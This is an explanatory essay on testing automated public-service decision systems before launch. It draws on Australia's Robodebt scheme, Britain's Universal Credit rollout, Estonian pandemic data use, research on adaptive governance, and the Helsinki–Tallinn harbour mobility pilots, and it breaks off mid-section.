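# Adaptive and Agile Government: Testing Automated Public Services Before They Are Deployed

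## Background: automated decisions and the risk of a single large launch

Public bodies use software to make, recommend or rank decisions about people, such as who gets a housing benefit, which building permit an inspector looks at first, or what answer a resident receives about a parking fine. Software that does this for a public body is an automated decision system, whether or not it uses artificial intelligence. Governments have often specified such systems in full, bought or built them, and switched them on for everybody. The alternative is to try a system on a small scale first and use the results to decide whether to expand it. Ralf-Martin Soe and Wolfgang Drechsler argued in 2018 that cities should take this approach.

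### Three kinds of system

"AI in government" covers kinds of software that have very little in common. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) sorts them into five classes, but three broad kinds are enough for most purposes.

A fixed-rule system applies rules that a programmer wrote. A benefits office might use one to check an applicant's age and income against the thresholds in the law and then grant or refuse the claim. Anyone who can read the code can trace the result, but readable rules can still do harm. Rystrøm and colleagues give the example of a rule that refuses a benefit to anyone with more than six months of continuous unemployment on record. Although the rule doesn't mention sex, it may exclude women who took maternity leave.

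A predictive model derives its rule from past cases instead of using one written by a person. The same office might train a model on its old fraud investigations and use it to rank new claims by how much they resemble the fraudulent ones. The model tends to reproduce flaws in the old decisions. In *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) describes how a program that a British medical school built in the 1980s from its earlier admission files reproduced the earlier selectors' bias against women and applicants with an immigrant background.

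A language-model assistant writes its answer when someone asks a question, such as a café owner asking a city's website which permits she needs to put tables on the pavement. Officials therefore cannot check every possible answer beforehand, and the same question worded differently may get a different answer.

In many services an official makes the final decision based on the computer's output, but officials who lack the time, context or skills to judge a case tend to approve whatever the computer has prepared. Zuiderveen Borgesius therefore concludes that many of the risks are similar for fully and partly automated decisions.

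### From specification to launch

To acquire a new system, an agency usually starts by writing a specification that lists what the software must do. It then publishes a tender, and the winning supplier signs a contract to meet the specification. The supplier builds the system or adapts an existing product, the agency checks the result against the specification, and the system goes live.

The outcome depends almost entirely on the specification, which the agency writes when it knows least about how the system will behave. If the specification is wrong, a supplier can meet every requirement and still deliver a harmful system. Zuiderveen Borgesius observes that the effects of choices made before procurement or during design sometimes become apparent only in real use, and that the buyer often made few of those choices itself. Heavy reliance on private vendors also limits transparency and independent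 auditing, as Dedyaev (2026) points out in *Algorithmic Governance in the United States*.

The contract is fixed by launch day, so an agency that wants changes must pay for them, and under EU procurement law a substantial change can force a new tender. Agile development, which builds software in short cycles and tests each one with users, is partly a reaction to this. Automation also spreads mistakes more widely. When a caseworker misreads a rule, colleagues may still handle the same kind of file correctly, but software with the same misreading gets every such file wrong in every office. The people affected must then realise that an official letter is wrong, gather the evidence and appeal.

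### Robodebt: how averaging made debts

Australia's Robodebt scheme is the best-documented example, and its central calculation was simple enough to do by hand. In 2014 the Department of Human Services, which paid social security benefits, could review about 30,000 recipients a year, but tax records for 2013–14 showed possible discrepancies for 260,000. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), an inquiry into six people involved in the scheme, reproduces the emails in which officials proposed calculating the debts automatically and no longer asking employers to verify them.

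Australian law assesses a recipient's earnings fortnight by fortnight. The tax office's figure covered a whole year. The scheme bridged the gap as follows:

1. Take the person's annual earnings from the tax office and spread them evenly over the year's 26 fortnights.
2. Compare this average with what the person declared for each fortnight on benefit.
3. Where the average is higher, ask the person to explain the difference.
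4. If the person does not disprove it, treat the difference as undeclared income and demand the "overpaid" benefit back.

Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, then loses her job and spends the other 13 fortnights on a benefit of A$500 a fortnight, truthfully declaring no income. Suppose also that the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight. Averaging her annual earnings of A$26,000 gives A$1,000 for every fortnight, including those in which she earned nothing. At that income, her benefit would have been A$50. The calculation therefore shows an overpayment of A$450 in each of the 13 fortnights she was on the benefit, and a total debt of A$5,850, even though she owes nothing.

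Averaging is reliable only for people with steady pay, and the typical recipient of unemployment or student benefits does not have steady pay all year. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report on averaging for the later public inquiry, explained on Austaxpolicy that students fared especially badly because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide, so a year's total covers both months of study and months of work.

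### What the department tested, and what it did with the results

Robodebt was tested before it went national. In November 2014 an official applied averaging to records from 2010–11 and found an overpayment in 94% of cases. A unit under pressure to find savings could have seen that as good news. A more useful test compared averaged debts with those staff had worked out manually, and just over 95% of them differed, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). So before any minister approved the idea, the department behind Robodebt had evidence that its method nearly always produced the wrong amount.

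Legal advice could also have answered this question. The Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the policy and the legislation, asked its own advisers about the proposal. A policy adviser replied on 7 November 2014 that averaging did not accord with the legislation, and a lawyer added on 18 December that debts calculated this way might not be consistent with it. Social Services pressed the point in January 2015, and officials at Human Services responded by removing the word "averaging" from the papers. The proposal that reached a Cabinet committee in March 2015 stated that the way the department assessed income would not change. *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), the Federal Court's latest judgment on the scheme, records that the government expected the wider package to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

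A pilot followed in May and June 2015, first with 1,000 recipients and then with 1,600. Staff handled these cases manually because the online platform was not yet working. About 60% of the recipients never responded to the department, a much higher proportion than the budget papers had assumed. This was a crucial finding because not responding triggered an averaged debt. Officials drafted a brief on the results for the head of the department, but an email in November 2015 recorded that it would go no further. By then, the manual version of the scheme had been running since 1 July.

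The online platform had its own pilot, which also went badly. Scott Britton, a manager on the project, told the National Anti-Corruption Commission that its problems were extensive and far from resolved: the software was late and incomplete, the letters were unclear, and many recipients could not deal with the department online. Britton resisted a launch until September 2016, went on leave, and learned while away that the department had ended the pilot and gone live. The Attorney-General's Department says the platform entered production on 11 July 2016, but the faults were still there on either date. The hurry came from pressure to deliver savings the government had already counted, not from a supplier's contract, and that pressure meant that stopping was never an option.

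### What followed

By October 2016, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates grievances against federal agencies, was receiving many complaints. Those about benefit debts and data matching almost tripled in December. Individual appeals did little to stop the scheme. In June 2016, one tribunal member upheld an averaged debt because there was no other way to calculate it. In November, the department's lawyers advised waiving a debt of A$2,495 in full before a second-tier hearing, partly because a defence would cost more than the debt and partly because the hearing might bring up the averaging process. That recipient no longer owed the debt, but the department kept using averaging, even though many other tribunal decisions rejected it.

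It paused the online system in January 2017, reworked parts of it and resumed. In April 2017, the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme complied with the law, after officials had given the office a false account of the 2014 advice. The government did not announce that it would stop raising debts based on averages alone until November 2019, two months after the Solicitor-General had advised that aspects of averaging breached social security law.

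According to Beach, the Commonwealth had by then unlawfully asserted at least A$1.763 billion in debts against about 433,000 people, and had recovered about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them through deductions from later benefits, tax refunds and bank accounts. The government cancelled the averaged debts and repaid the money. A first class action settlement in 2021 added A$112 million. The court set that settlement aside on 23 June 2026, after new evidence emerged about what officials knew, and approved a further sum of up to A$548.5 million: A$475 million in compensation, A$60 million for administration and A$13.5 million in legal costs. SBS reports that about 125,000 people have registered to share the compensation. The last payments should arrive by the end of July 2028, thirteen years after the scheme began. Beach also refers to many documented deaths connected to the debts, and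 the new settlement covers people who became mentally ill after someone close to them died in this way.

A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, examined the scheme in 2022 and 2023. It called Robodebt "neither fair nor legal" and found that the Cabinet proposal was likely to mislead ministers about averaging, and that two departments had acted to deceive the Ombudsman. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later investigated six people and found that two had engaged in corrupt conduct and four had not. One of the two had misled officials at Social Services while the proposal was being prepared, and the other had misled the Ombudsman.

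### Working and lawful are separate questions

If the 2014 comparison had been more favourable, with averaged debts matching the manual ones in 95% of cases, the department would have had good evidence that its method worked, but still no proper legal basis for demanding money from anyone on the strength of an average alone. The law required evidence for each debt, which an overall accuracy rate does not provide. The Royal Commission accepted averaging as lawful where other evidence, such as the recipient's own confirmation of a regular wage, showed that the average matched real income.

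A trial can establish facts that lawyers need, such as counts that help show whether a neutral-looking rule excludes women. But a lawyer can determine whether a statute permits a method by reading the statute, before anyone runs anything. In Robodebt this took seven weeks, and the formal advice was one sentence long. A second legal problem came to light in a similar way. In June 2016 an investigator in the Ombudsman's office noticed on a presentation slide that the department planned to add a 10% recovery fee automatically when a person did not respond. She asked whether anyone had taken legal advice, and a departmental lawyer then confirmed that the automatic fee would not satisfy the Social Security Act.

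A pilot may also make a scheme seem lawful. In August 2016 the department tried to reassure its staff by circulating a recorded conversation between two officials, which claimed that Legal Services had been involved "from day one" and through the pilot. Yet the Attorney-General's Department notes that, as late as 6 January 2017, Human Services had obtained no advice on whether averaging, as the scheme used it, was lawful. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) accordingly covers legality and testing in separate recommendations. Every new budget proposal should state whether the law must change first and attach any legal advice, and agencies should test new programmes with recipients foremost in mind.

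### Trial, pilot, shadow mode, sandbox

A trial is any limited test of a system before full deployment. The narrower terms differ mainly in who can get hurt.

A pilot uses a system in a real service for a limited time, for some of the people or places it is meant to serve. Its outputs have real effects. The 2,600 Australians in the May and June 2015 pilot, for example, were actual recipients under review.

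In shadow mode, the system runs on real cases without affecting anyone, and the agency compares its outputs with the decisions its officials make as usual. The 2014 comparison of averaged and manual debts came close to this, but it used past records.

"Sandbox" has two meanings. A regulatory sandbox is a programme in which a regulator supervises and guides the testing of a new system, sometimes under relaxed rules. An operational sandbox is a technical environment, isolated from live services, in which engineers test software and data. In an operational sandbox, engineers might have caught some of the Robodebt platform's software faults, but they could not have learned that 60% of recipients would never reply.

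## Adaptive governance and agile government

Australia's Department of Human Services launched Robodebt nationally despite its own test results. Researchers call the ability to do better "adaptive governance" or "agile government", and people often use these terms as if they meant the same thing.

Agile government applies the short cycles and user tests of agile software development to the work of public bodies in general. Adaptive governance refers to institutional arrangements that let government learn and change course while staying stable and accountable. These arrangements cover who may decide, how lessons from front-line staff reach the people who can act on them, and how much can change at once.

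A team can be agile inside a department that is not adaptive. If the Robodebt developers had rewritten their letters every fortnight in response to complaints, the letters would have become clearer but would still have demanded money that people did not owe, unless someone with the authority to drop income averaging had also heard the complaints.

### Two origins

The *Manifesto for Agile Software Development* set out the principles of agile work in 2001, and businesses and governments later extended them from software to services and whole organisations.

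Adaptive governance comes from research on social-ecological systems, meaning people and the natural surroundings they depend on. *Towards a typology of adaptive governance in the digital government context* (Wang, Medaglia and Zheng) traces the term to work from 2003 and to problems such as deforestation, climate change and cross-border pollution. Nobody can predict exactly how a forest will respond to a new rule, so a fixed plan soon goes out of date. Forest managers have to keep watching and adjusting, and residents may notice a change before the ministry does.

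In *Adaptive governance*, Janssen and van der Voort (2016) called for applying the idea to government in the digital age. They start from the problem that work and decisions move at different speeds. Staff in daily operations can react within days, a software team works in cycles of a few weeks, budgets are set yearly, and an agreement among several independent organisations can take years. A lesson learned quickly may therefore need a decision that takes much longer. A team might find in its second week of testing that older applicants cannot manage an online form, but the money for a telephone line may have to wait for the next budget, and a change in who qualifies may have to wait for parliament.

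Their remedies include letting staff close to a problem decide more, acting faster on proposals from below, and delaying decisions that are hard to reverse. But the procedures and hierarchies that slow a public body down also make it possible to find out who took a decision, and they help the body treat people fairly. If every local office changes the rules as it learns, two people with the same income may get different answers.

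Janssen and van der Voort therefore favour "ambidextrous" organisations, which keep some separation between the part that tries new things and the part that runs services. An organisation must also know which of its parts can change and which should stay as they are, but how to tell them apart remains a hard, open question. Their article is a short editorial that takes its strategies from earlier literature, not from a test of their own.

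### The Dutch response to COVID-19

Four years later, Janssen and van der Voort's *Agile and adaptive governance in crisis response* distinguished the two concepts more sharply by examining the Dutch response to the pandemic. The clearest example is the search for a contact-tracing app. On 7 April 2020 the Dutch government called on companies to develop one, and within a week they had produced seven. By 17 April the Data Protection Authority had criticised the apps on privacy grounds, and it also faulted the minister for not setting clear requirements. The government adopted none of the seven. The developers had worked as quickly as agile methods require, but they had no settled privacy rules to build into the apps from the start.

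By contrast, officials had written the government's crisis protocol in 2016 as an extra layer of bureaucracy for emergencies. It gave coordinating roles to the prime minister and the ministers of justice and health, and an advisory role to the national public health institute. This extra layer made the government faster when the virus arrived, because nobody had to negotiate who was in charge.

Acting quickly also had drawbacks. The government doubled intensive care capacity by 5 April and then turned to testing, but protective equipment stayed scarce until mid-May. Critics said that the advisers, mostly virologists, were badly placed to foresee such shortages. Janssen and van der Voort conclude that responding quickly to an immediate problem can keep a government from dealing with a more important one.

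They explain the difference with two learning loops. In the first, an organisation corrects its actions but keeps its goals and rules, as when it fixes a faulty app. In the second, it changes the rules and institutions themselves, as when it writes privacy requirements before the next emergency.

The Dutch case illustrates the distinction well but proves little. Janssen and van der Voort's paper is an opinion piece, which the journal accepted on the day it arrived in June 2020, and they did not set out to judge whether the Dutch response worked. Other countries also had trouble with their tracing apps, so better institutions might not have produced a usable one.

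### Who decides and who answers

Wang and colleagues ask the narrower question of who makes the decisions, and who has to answer for them, when a government runs an IT project with outside organisations. They define accountability as a possible obligation to explain one's actions to someone who may judge them and impose consequences.

Wang and colleagues studied four such projects in China and found that the partners could share decisions without sharing accountability to the same degree. For example, a city and a software firm might choose the features of a parking app together, while only the city has to answer for the app's failures. Wang and colleagues derive three types of adaptive governance from such combinations: polycentric, agile and organic. Their scheme therefore makes agile governance a type of adaptive governance, whereas Janssen and van der Voort treat the two as distinct.

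The typology is useful for asking who holds power in a partnership. It cannot show that adaptive governance works, because Wang and colleagues chose the four projects for already having its features. They also define accountability as what each partner owes to the collaboration, and explicitly exclude what officials owe to citizens, such as a driver wrongly fined for parking.

### Universal Credit: what "test and learn" changed

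In 2010 Britain's Department for Work and Pensions announced that a single payment, Universal Credit, would replace six means-tested benefits. The department planned to invest £2.2 billion and move eight million households to the new payment by October 2017. It also expected 300,000 more people to find work, and fraud and error to fall by £2.1 billion a year.

In its first attempt at Universal Credit, the department used a project management approach that it had never tried on anything so large and complex. By September 2013 it had spent £425 million, over 70% of it on IT, and had written off £34 million of the new systems. The National Audit Office, which audits public spending for Parliament, found that the department had no adequate measures of progress and no detailed view of how Universal Credit was meant to work. The government had already reset the programme that spring, after its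 Major Projects Authority raised serious concerns.

The National Audit Office's *Rolling out Universal Credit* (2018) describes how the department ran two systems side by side after the reset. The interim "live service" used software from before the reset and took the simplest claims first, mainly from single, childless people who were out of work and had no housing costs. It had cost £837 million by March 2018, and the department did not plan to reuse most of its software. Meanwhile, developers built the permanent "full service" in the largest agile project the British government had attempted. From May 2016 the department opened it at five to ten jobcentres a month. It called the approach "test and learn".

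The programme learned some lessons quickly. After social landlords and councils complained about how rents were checked, the developers built an online portal in 2017 that let landlords confirm them. Staff sent in more than 1,500 comments in April 2018 alone. Real use also showed that the department had overestimated how many claimants would prove their identity online. It had expected 90%, but 38% managed it. Auditors found that the agile team worked well together and mainly followed good practice, so the programme is a fair test of what these methods can do.

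Problems with the policy itself were harder to fix, because developers could change a form themselves but policy changes needed ministers. In 2017 the department paid about 113,000 new claims late, a quarter of the total, by an average of four weeks. Councils and housing associations reported rising rent arrears, and food bank use grew in at least some areas. The department replied that hardship should not occur, because claimants could ask for an advance, and it often dismissed evidence to the contrary. Its own survey, published in June 2018, found that four in ten claimants were in financial difficulty. Policy did change when concerns built up enough to interest Parliament, as in the November 2017 Budget, which ended a seven-day waiting period and allowed larger advances.

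Universal Credit's many delays look at first like a verdict on agile methods. The reasons that the National Audit Office recorded in 2018, and those in the National Audit Office's *Progress in implementing Universal Credit* (2024), point largely elsewhere:

| When the date was set | Completion due | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Original plan | October 2017 | |
| July 2016 | March 2022 | Policy changes in the 2015 Budget, plus spare time for further slippage |
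| June 2018 | March 2023 | New rules to protect the incomes of people moving from old benefits |
| Autumn 2022 | 2028 | Savings of nearly £1 billion from moving many sick and disabled claimants later |

The last of these delays saved money because the claimants would have received more in total on Universal Credit. The plan has since changed again, and the Institute for Government, a think tank, puts completion at the end of 2026, nearly nine years late.

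Agile working contributed to the delays. Developers kept adding features in response to feedback, which held up the automation of basic tasks such as calculating payments. The department set no milestones for finishing that work and considered this consistent with agile methods. In 2018 each claim cost £699 to handle, four times the eventual target of £173, though Civil Service World later reported a fall to £301. By December 2023 the estimated cost of implementation had reached £2.9 billion, £912 million more than in the 2018 business case.

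Introducing the programme in small steps also did not keep it reversible. By 2018 it had reshaped the jobcentres and the work of 12,000 staff, and auditors saw no realistic alternative to continuing. This weakens the case for treating a gradual rollout as a kind of trial, since a trial should leave the option of stopping.

The new system did prove useful in an emergency. Between 1 March and 26 May 2020 the department received 2.4 million new claims, and it paid people promptly by handling cases online and suspending some checks. Fraud and error rose as a result. The department concluded that the old benefits could not have handled so many claims, which is plausible, although it was judging its own work.

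The final stage repeated a problem from Robodebt, where planners had guessed how many people would respond to a letter. The department wrote to people on the old benefits and told them to claim Universal Credit or lose their payments. It tested the process on 1,848 claimants in 2022, but its plans initially assumed that only 3% of households would fail to move. By December 2023, 21% of the households whose cases had closed had lost their benefit without making a claim. The department then raised its planning assumption to 26% for households that received only tax credits.

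The National Audit Office noted that the Department for Work and Pensions did not fully understand why people failed to claim, and that it took reassurance from the small number of complaints. By the end of March 2026, according to the department, 360,030 people had lost an old benefit without claiming the new one, 15% of those who had received a notice. Some may no longer have qualified or needed the money, but the number of complaints cannot show how many people this was true of.

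### The Estonian tax authority in the pandemic

Universal Credit is mainly a case of agile methods. *Governing in Turbulence* (Onno, 2026), a doctoral thesis at Tallinn University of Technology, is more directly about adaptive capacity, including whether a public body can change under pressure and whether the change lasts.

In 2020, other agencies suddenly needed the Estonian Tax and Customs Board's data on incomes, business turnover and tax arrears. Onno followed three of the routines that relied on this data: giving financial support to people and firms, estimating the economic effect of restrictions, and informing the Board's own managers.

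All three organizations changed quickly. Enterprise Estonia, a public agency that supported firms, had been examining applications one by one. With the Board's data and automated models, it could decide hundreds at once. The Unemployment Insurance Fund, which had served only employees, began to support businesses and used turnover data for the first time. The Board's managers had been getting monthly overviews in which some figures were delayed by two months, so analysts built dashboards with more current data.

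Most of this ended with the pandemic, including the mass decisions and the data exchanges that supported them. Some of the automated reports fell out of use but could be switched on again in another crisis. Only a few changes lasted. The Board had put fuel sales figures on its website to reduce enquiries, and it kept publishing them. One analyst, who constantly received requests for tax figures, automated the work in three days and kept using the result.

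Onno gives several reasons why so little lasted:

- The legal basis for much of the data sharing covered only the pandemic, and any other use needed new law.
- The sense of urgency faded, and with it the pressure to change.
- A lasting change needed "agency", meaning someone who wanted it and was willing to push for it.
- Organisations depended on what they already had. Those with working online services adapted easily, while others could hardly build them in the middle of a crisis.

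Also, only a few specialists at first understood the Board's data well enough to answer the requests, and there was little time to train others.

Not every lapsed change was a failure. An agency has no reason to keep making mass decisions about pandemic aid once the aid has ended. The expiry of the data-sharing rules also protected taxpayers. One official saw a possible use for the same data in surveillance, which would have needed a new legal basis and so a new public decision. Janssen and van der Voort had this kind of stability in mind when they warned against too much change.

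Crises are also a poor time for experiments. Onno and colleagues interviewed 66 officials in Estonia and Finland and identified four conflicts. Experiments take time, but officials in a crisis need answers within hours or days. Experiments must be allowed to fail, but the public expects certainty. They also need attention from experts who have little to spare, and their results may not apply once normal conditions return. In a crisis, Onno and colleagues therefore prefer small pilots and designs that staff can revise in response to feedback over randomised trials. Politicians' fear of blame is another obstacle.

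### Is adaptive governance more than a slogan?

Almost any public body can call itself adaptive, because it can describe changing course as learning and staying the same as preserving stability. Supporters of the idea partly concede this. Janssen and van der Voort wrote in 2020 that there were no strict operational standards for judging a government's ability to learn, and Wang and colleagues found no established definition of the term in digital government.

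Onno tries to supply the missing content by naming two capabilities that an outsider could look for. A data capability is the ability to collect, process and analyse different types of information. An experimentation capability is the ability to design, run and evaluate interventions such as pilots. Either should help an organisation through three steps, which she takes from business research:

1. Sensing: it notices a change or an opportunity.
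2. Seizing: it commits people and money to a response.
3. Transforming: it changes its regular way of working.

Onno examined whether the third step happened at the Board by comparing what staff did before and during the pandemic, and by looking at how often they used the data and whether the change continued afterwards. An organisation that can adjust in this way has adaptive capacity, but it has adaptive governance only when such learning is a normal part of how it makes decisions.

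This is an improvement because the answer can be no. At the Board, the answer was mostly no, since Onno found plenty of capacity but few lasting changes. Someone else could repeat the exercise at another agency and get a different result.

However, it is not a measure, because Onno sets no threshold for how much change is enough. She also acknowledges that the components of the experimentation capability still need to be properly described. Her evidence on routines comes from nine interviews about a single tax authority, where she has headed the analysis unit. That position gave her unusual access, but it makes an independent study more necessary.

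The larger gap is that the three steps include no test of whether a change was lawful or did any good. Robodebt would meet all three, because the Department of Human Services sensed an opportunity in the tax records, seized it with staff and software, and transformed how it raised debts for more than four years. The department also ignored its own evidence that the debts were wrong, and the framework has no criterion for deciding which of these signals it should have acted on.

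Researchers can therefore use Onno's work to observe adaptive governance, but not yet to rank governments or to tell good learning from bad. Her work is most useful before a trial begins, when an agency can write down which routine the results might change, who has the power to change it, and whether the legal basis will outlast the trial. Soe and Drechsler's 2018 model for cities deals with part of this by placing the trial before the purchase, while the city can still decide not to buy.

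## Trials before purchase: the Helsinki and Tallinn model

*Agile local governments* (Soe and Drechsler, 2018) proposes that a city should run an agile, open, bottom-up and experimental trial before it buys any information system. Any firm may offer a solution, the ideas come from firms and users instead of a central plan, and the city accepts that the product may fail. Once the city has seen what works, it holds an ordinary tender. Soe and Drechsler call this the "adaptive model" and base it on their observation of the Helsinki and Tallinn city governments testing transport software together.

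Helsinki and Tallinn lie less than 100 km apart across the Gulf of Finland, and people make over eight million ferry journeys between them each year. Each city had digital services that worked for its own residents but not for visitors from the other. Most drivers in Tallinn paid for parking by text message, which visiting Finns could not do without an Estonian SIM card. Estonians in Helsinki needed a smartphone app and a credit card. A trial with ferry passengers would soon expose such problems, which a city can easily miss when it writes a tender with its own residents in mind.

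### Public value and New Public Management

Soe and Drechsler build the model on a dispute about how to run public bodies. New Public Management grew out of the budget troubles of the 1970s and the belief that governments should work more like businesses, with targets, contracts and competition. Public value, a doctrine that Mark Moore set out in 1995, judges public bodies by service quality, social outcomes and trust, and not by efficiency alone. Soe (2018), in *A Tale of Two Smart Cities*, a doctoral thesis that includes the joint paper, compares the two:

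| | New Public Management | Public value |
|---|---|---|
| Overall goal | Government that works better and costs less | Meeting social expectations |
| Public interest | The sum of individual preferences | Collective preferences |
| Objectives | Controlling inputs and outputs, responding to customers | Several objectives, which shift over time |
| Accountability | Upwards, through performance contracts | Several systems at once |
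| Delivery | Private firms or tightly defined arm's-length agencies | Whichever arrangement suits the case |

The harbours illustrate these differences. Every truck driver would like to park beside the terminal, and adding up those wishes makes a case for a bigger truck park, but the city as a whole may prefer to build homes there. Under a performance contract, a firm that manages the queue answers to the city for its length. On the public value view, somebody must also answer to the residents affected by the noise and to the other city across the water. Soe argues that New Public Management encourages cities to compete and their departments to work in isolation, which is poorly suited to a shared ferry route.

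Soe acknowledges that nobody has defined public value precisely. One inventory he cites lists 72 public values in seven categories. He keeps only service quality, social outcomes and trust.

The case for trials depends less on this dispute than Soe and Drechsler suggest. Even a manager who cares only about cost has good reason to test a product before signing a contract, and the two cities chose their pilots through competition between firms, a favourite tool of New Public Management. The choice of doctrine matters more when a city decides what its trial should measure. Robodebt's income averaging looked good when judged on savings alone, but officials who cared about fairness and trust would have asked whether the debts were real.

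### The argument, step by step

The reasoning behind the model runs roughly as follows:

1. Procurement rules generally make a public buyer describe a product in detail before the tender.
2. City officials often know too little about new technology to describe the best solution.
3. They can learn more by developing software in-house or by testing outside products on a small scale.
4. Small, open trials show officials what is on the market and how people respond to it.
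5. The city can use these lessons when it writes the specification for the full purchase.
6. A trial should therefore come before each purchase.

Université Laval's *L'expérimentation des solutions agiles pour des programmes publics transfrontaliers*, a summary of the paper, describes such trials as a market test that adds feedback to the standard buying process.

EU procurement law allows buyers to describe what a product should achieve and leave the design to the bidders. Helsinki and Tallinn did this for one pilot under the ordinary open procedure. Even so, buyers tend to specify the design themselves. *Innovation procurement as key to cross-border ITS pilots* (Soe, 2020) cites surveys of hundreds of British suppliers, who complained of over-specified tenders, buyers who knew little about new technology, and too little contact with buyers before the contract.

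In-house development and outside trials are also less separate than the argument implies. Lember, Tõnurist and Kattel's study of Tallinn, *Smart City, Technological Capacity and Public Procurement*, argues that a public body with few technical skills can hardly keep up with what firms offer. Such a body would also struggle to judge the results of a trial.

The first competition between Helsinki and Tallinn attracted 35 ideas, and the organisers funded five, two from Finland and three from Estonia. According to Université Laval, the winners were easy to put into use and needed little or no connection to the partners' databases. Choosing such products makes sense for a quick test, but it favours stand-alone products. A benefits system is of little use until it can read records of income, address and family, so a trial without those connections misses much of what could go wrong.

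Finally, the premises do not support the word "each". An office renewing its word-processing licences knows what it is buying and would learn very little from a trial. The argument supports trials where the buyer is uncertain about something a trial could settle.

### Buying an outcome instead of a product

The cities put the model into practice in FinEst Smart Mobility, a project that ran from September 2016 to August 2019 to ease traffic around Helsinki's West Harbour and Tallinn's Old City Harbour. According to *Improving West Harbour*, the record kept by the funding programme, Interreg Central Baltic, the project had a budget of €1,822,649, of which the EU's regional development fund paid 79%. Helsinki had the largest share, €700,008, followed by Tallinn with €440,000. The other partners were the neighbouring city of Vantaa, the Estonian Road Administration, Helsinki's innovation company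 Forum Virium, and ITL Digital Lab, an Estonian non-profit that brings technology firms together.

The partners worked in two rounds. They first ran "mini-pilots", which lasted three months according to the project's brochure, FinEst Smart Mobility's *Sustainable intelligent transport solutions and cooperative mobility planning*. They then held tenders for larger pilots:

| What the buyers wanted | Buyer | Procedure | Budget |
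|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter truck queues at the ports | Helsinki and Tallinn | Open procedure | €162,000 |
| Support for the truck-queue system | Helsinki | Innovation partnership | €60,000 |
| Smoother traffic after ferries unload | Helsinki and Tallinn | Innovation partnership | €168,000 |
| An easier trip to Helsinki Airport for Estonians | Vantaa | Innovation partnership | €90,000 |

An innovation partnership is a procedure under the EU's 2014 directive on public procurement that combines development and purchase. It works like this:

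1. The buyer describes a need that no product on the market can meet and sets minimum requirements.
2. Firms apply to take part, and the buyer negotiates with those it invites. The minimum requirements and the award criteria are not open to negotiation.
3. The buyer chooses one or more partners on the best ratio of price to quality.
4. The partners develop their solutions in phases, with a target for each phase and payment in instalments.
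5. After any phase the buyer may end the partnership or drop a partner, provided that the tender documents mentioned this possibility.
6. The buyer may purchase the result without a new tender if it meets the agreed performance and stays within the agreed maximum cost.

In the harbour tenders, the cities specified the outcome and left the solution open. Vantaa asked for a better journey to the airport, and bidders could offer software, hardware, a transport service or a new business model. The buyers judged each proposal on its value to travellers, using profiles of typical users, and on its value to the transport system, such as less congestion or lower costs. In the truck tender, for example, drivers might be able to plan their breaks because they knew early enough which ferry to aim for, and the city might benefit because trucks spent less time at the port.

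An innovation partnership differs from Soe and Drechsler's model in two ways. In their model, the city holds an ordinary tender after the trial, so a rival firm can use what the city has learned to win the contract. An innovation partnership can lead straight to a purchase, which saves time but gives the firms in the trial an advantage that no other firm can challenge later. It is also limited to needs that existing products cannot meet, so it could never cover every purchase.

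This procedure may soon disappear. Clifford Chance's *EU Public Procurement Reform* (2026), a law firm's briefing on a draft regulation, lists it among the procedures due to be replaced. Another firm's briefing, McCann FitzGerald's *Proposed EU Public Procurement Regulation*, describes a new "innovation challenge procedure" in the draft, also meant for solutions not yet on the market. The European Commission presented its formal proposal on 9 September 2026 (Europalov, *Forordning om offentlige anskaffelser (forslag 2026)*, 2026). The proposal would cut the award procedures from five to three, according to The Next Web's *EU proposes a single procurement rulebook with a European preference*.

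### The pilots that ran

More than 250,000 trucks a year use the ferry route between Helsinki and Tallinn, and about 650 a day drive through the district around Helsinki's West Harbour, according to Forum Virium Helsinki's *4 smart mobility pilots to ease traffic*. Land near the ports has become valuable, and parking places for trucks are disappearing. The Estonian firm GoSwift built a service that gave each driver a time slot, suggested waiting areas outside the centre and called the truck forward in time for its ferry, allowing for traffic and weather. The 12-month pilot began on 1 February 2018 and covered only trips from Tallinn to Helsinki.

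Drivers showed little interest. Fewer than 100 Android phones had the app installed, although drivers could also use the service by text message, so total use may have been somewhat higher. Promotion at the port brought in a few more users. The project had hoped to cut each truck's time in the city by 5–10%, but Soe reports no measured saving. He lists less congestion from timely arrival among the project partners' "key results", but this was the idea behind the app, not a finding from the pilot. GoSwift did learn that drivers and dispatchers wanted traffic and parking information, and that dispatchers also wanted access to their whole fleet's bookings and as much automation as possible. The service could also have benefited from remote check-in.

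Every few hours, a ferry unloads many cars and trucks into Helsinki at once. Infotripla, a Finnish company, combined road data with ferry arrival times to predict the resulting traffic. The company gave traffic managers a dashboard, sent alerts on Twitter and suggested routes to drivers. The project partners reported that traffic managers reacted faster, but Soe gives no figures. Reaching car drivers remained difficult. The system later became part of a larger test programme in the harbour district, which also used data from traffic lights.

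**Ferry data.** Another Finnish firm, Fleetrange, published live ferry positions and estimated arrival times that other software could use, including Infotripla's. It collected about 14 million data points on some 4,000 voyages between May and October 2018 and in February 2019. The service was reliable apart from a bug in July and a crash in October. On average, ferries arrived about three minutes off schedule and departed about nine minutes off, so on a normal day the printed timetable would have served a traffic manager nearly as well. The live data would be most useful on the few days with long delays, which the averages don't show. The service had stopped by spring 2019, but the data remained public.

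No direct public transport ran from West Harbour to Helsinki Airport. The Finnish company Kyyti offered shared taxis, booked by app, that were supposed to be 25–50% faster than public transport. Between 21 September and 12 December 2018, the taxis made 148 trips in the Helsinki region and carried 251 passengers. Three trips went to the harbour, two started there, and two went to the airport. The tender budget was €90,000, or about €600 a trip, although it also paid for development.

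### The pilots that did not

Tallinn was responsible for a park-and-ride service for ferry passengers, which the project expected to cut the number of private cars at the ports by 5%. Drivers would leave their cars outside the centre and continue by public transport, and the service would rely on linked parking and ticket data from the two cities. Before the procurement stage, the plan proved too demanding for Ridango, the company that handled Tallinn's tickets and parking checks, and raised legal problems for Helsinki's regional transport authority.

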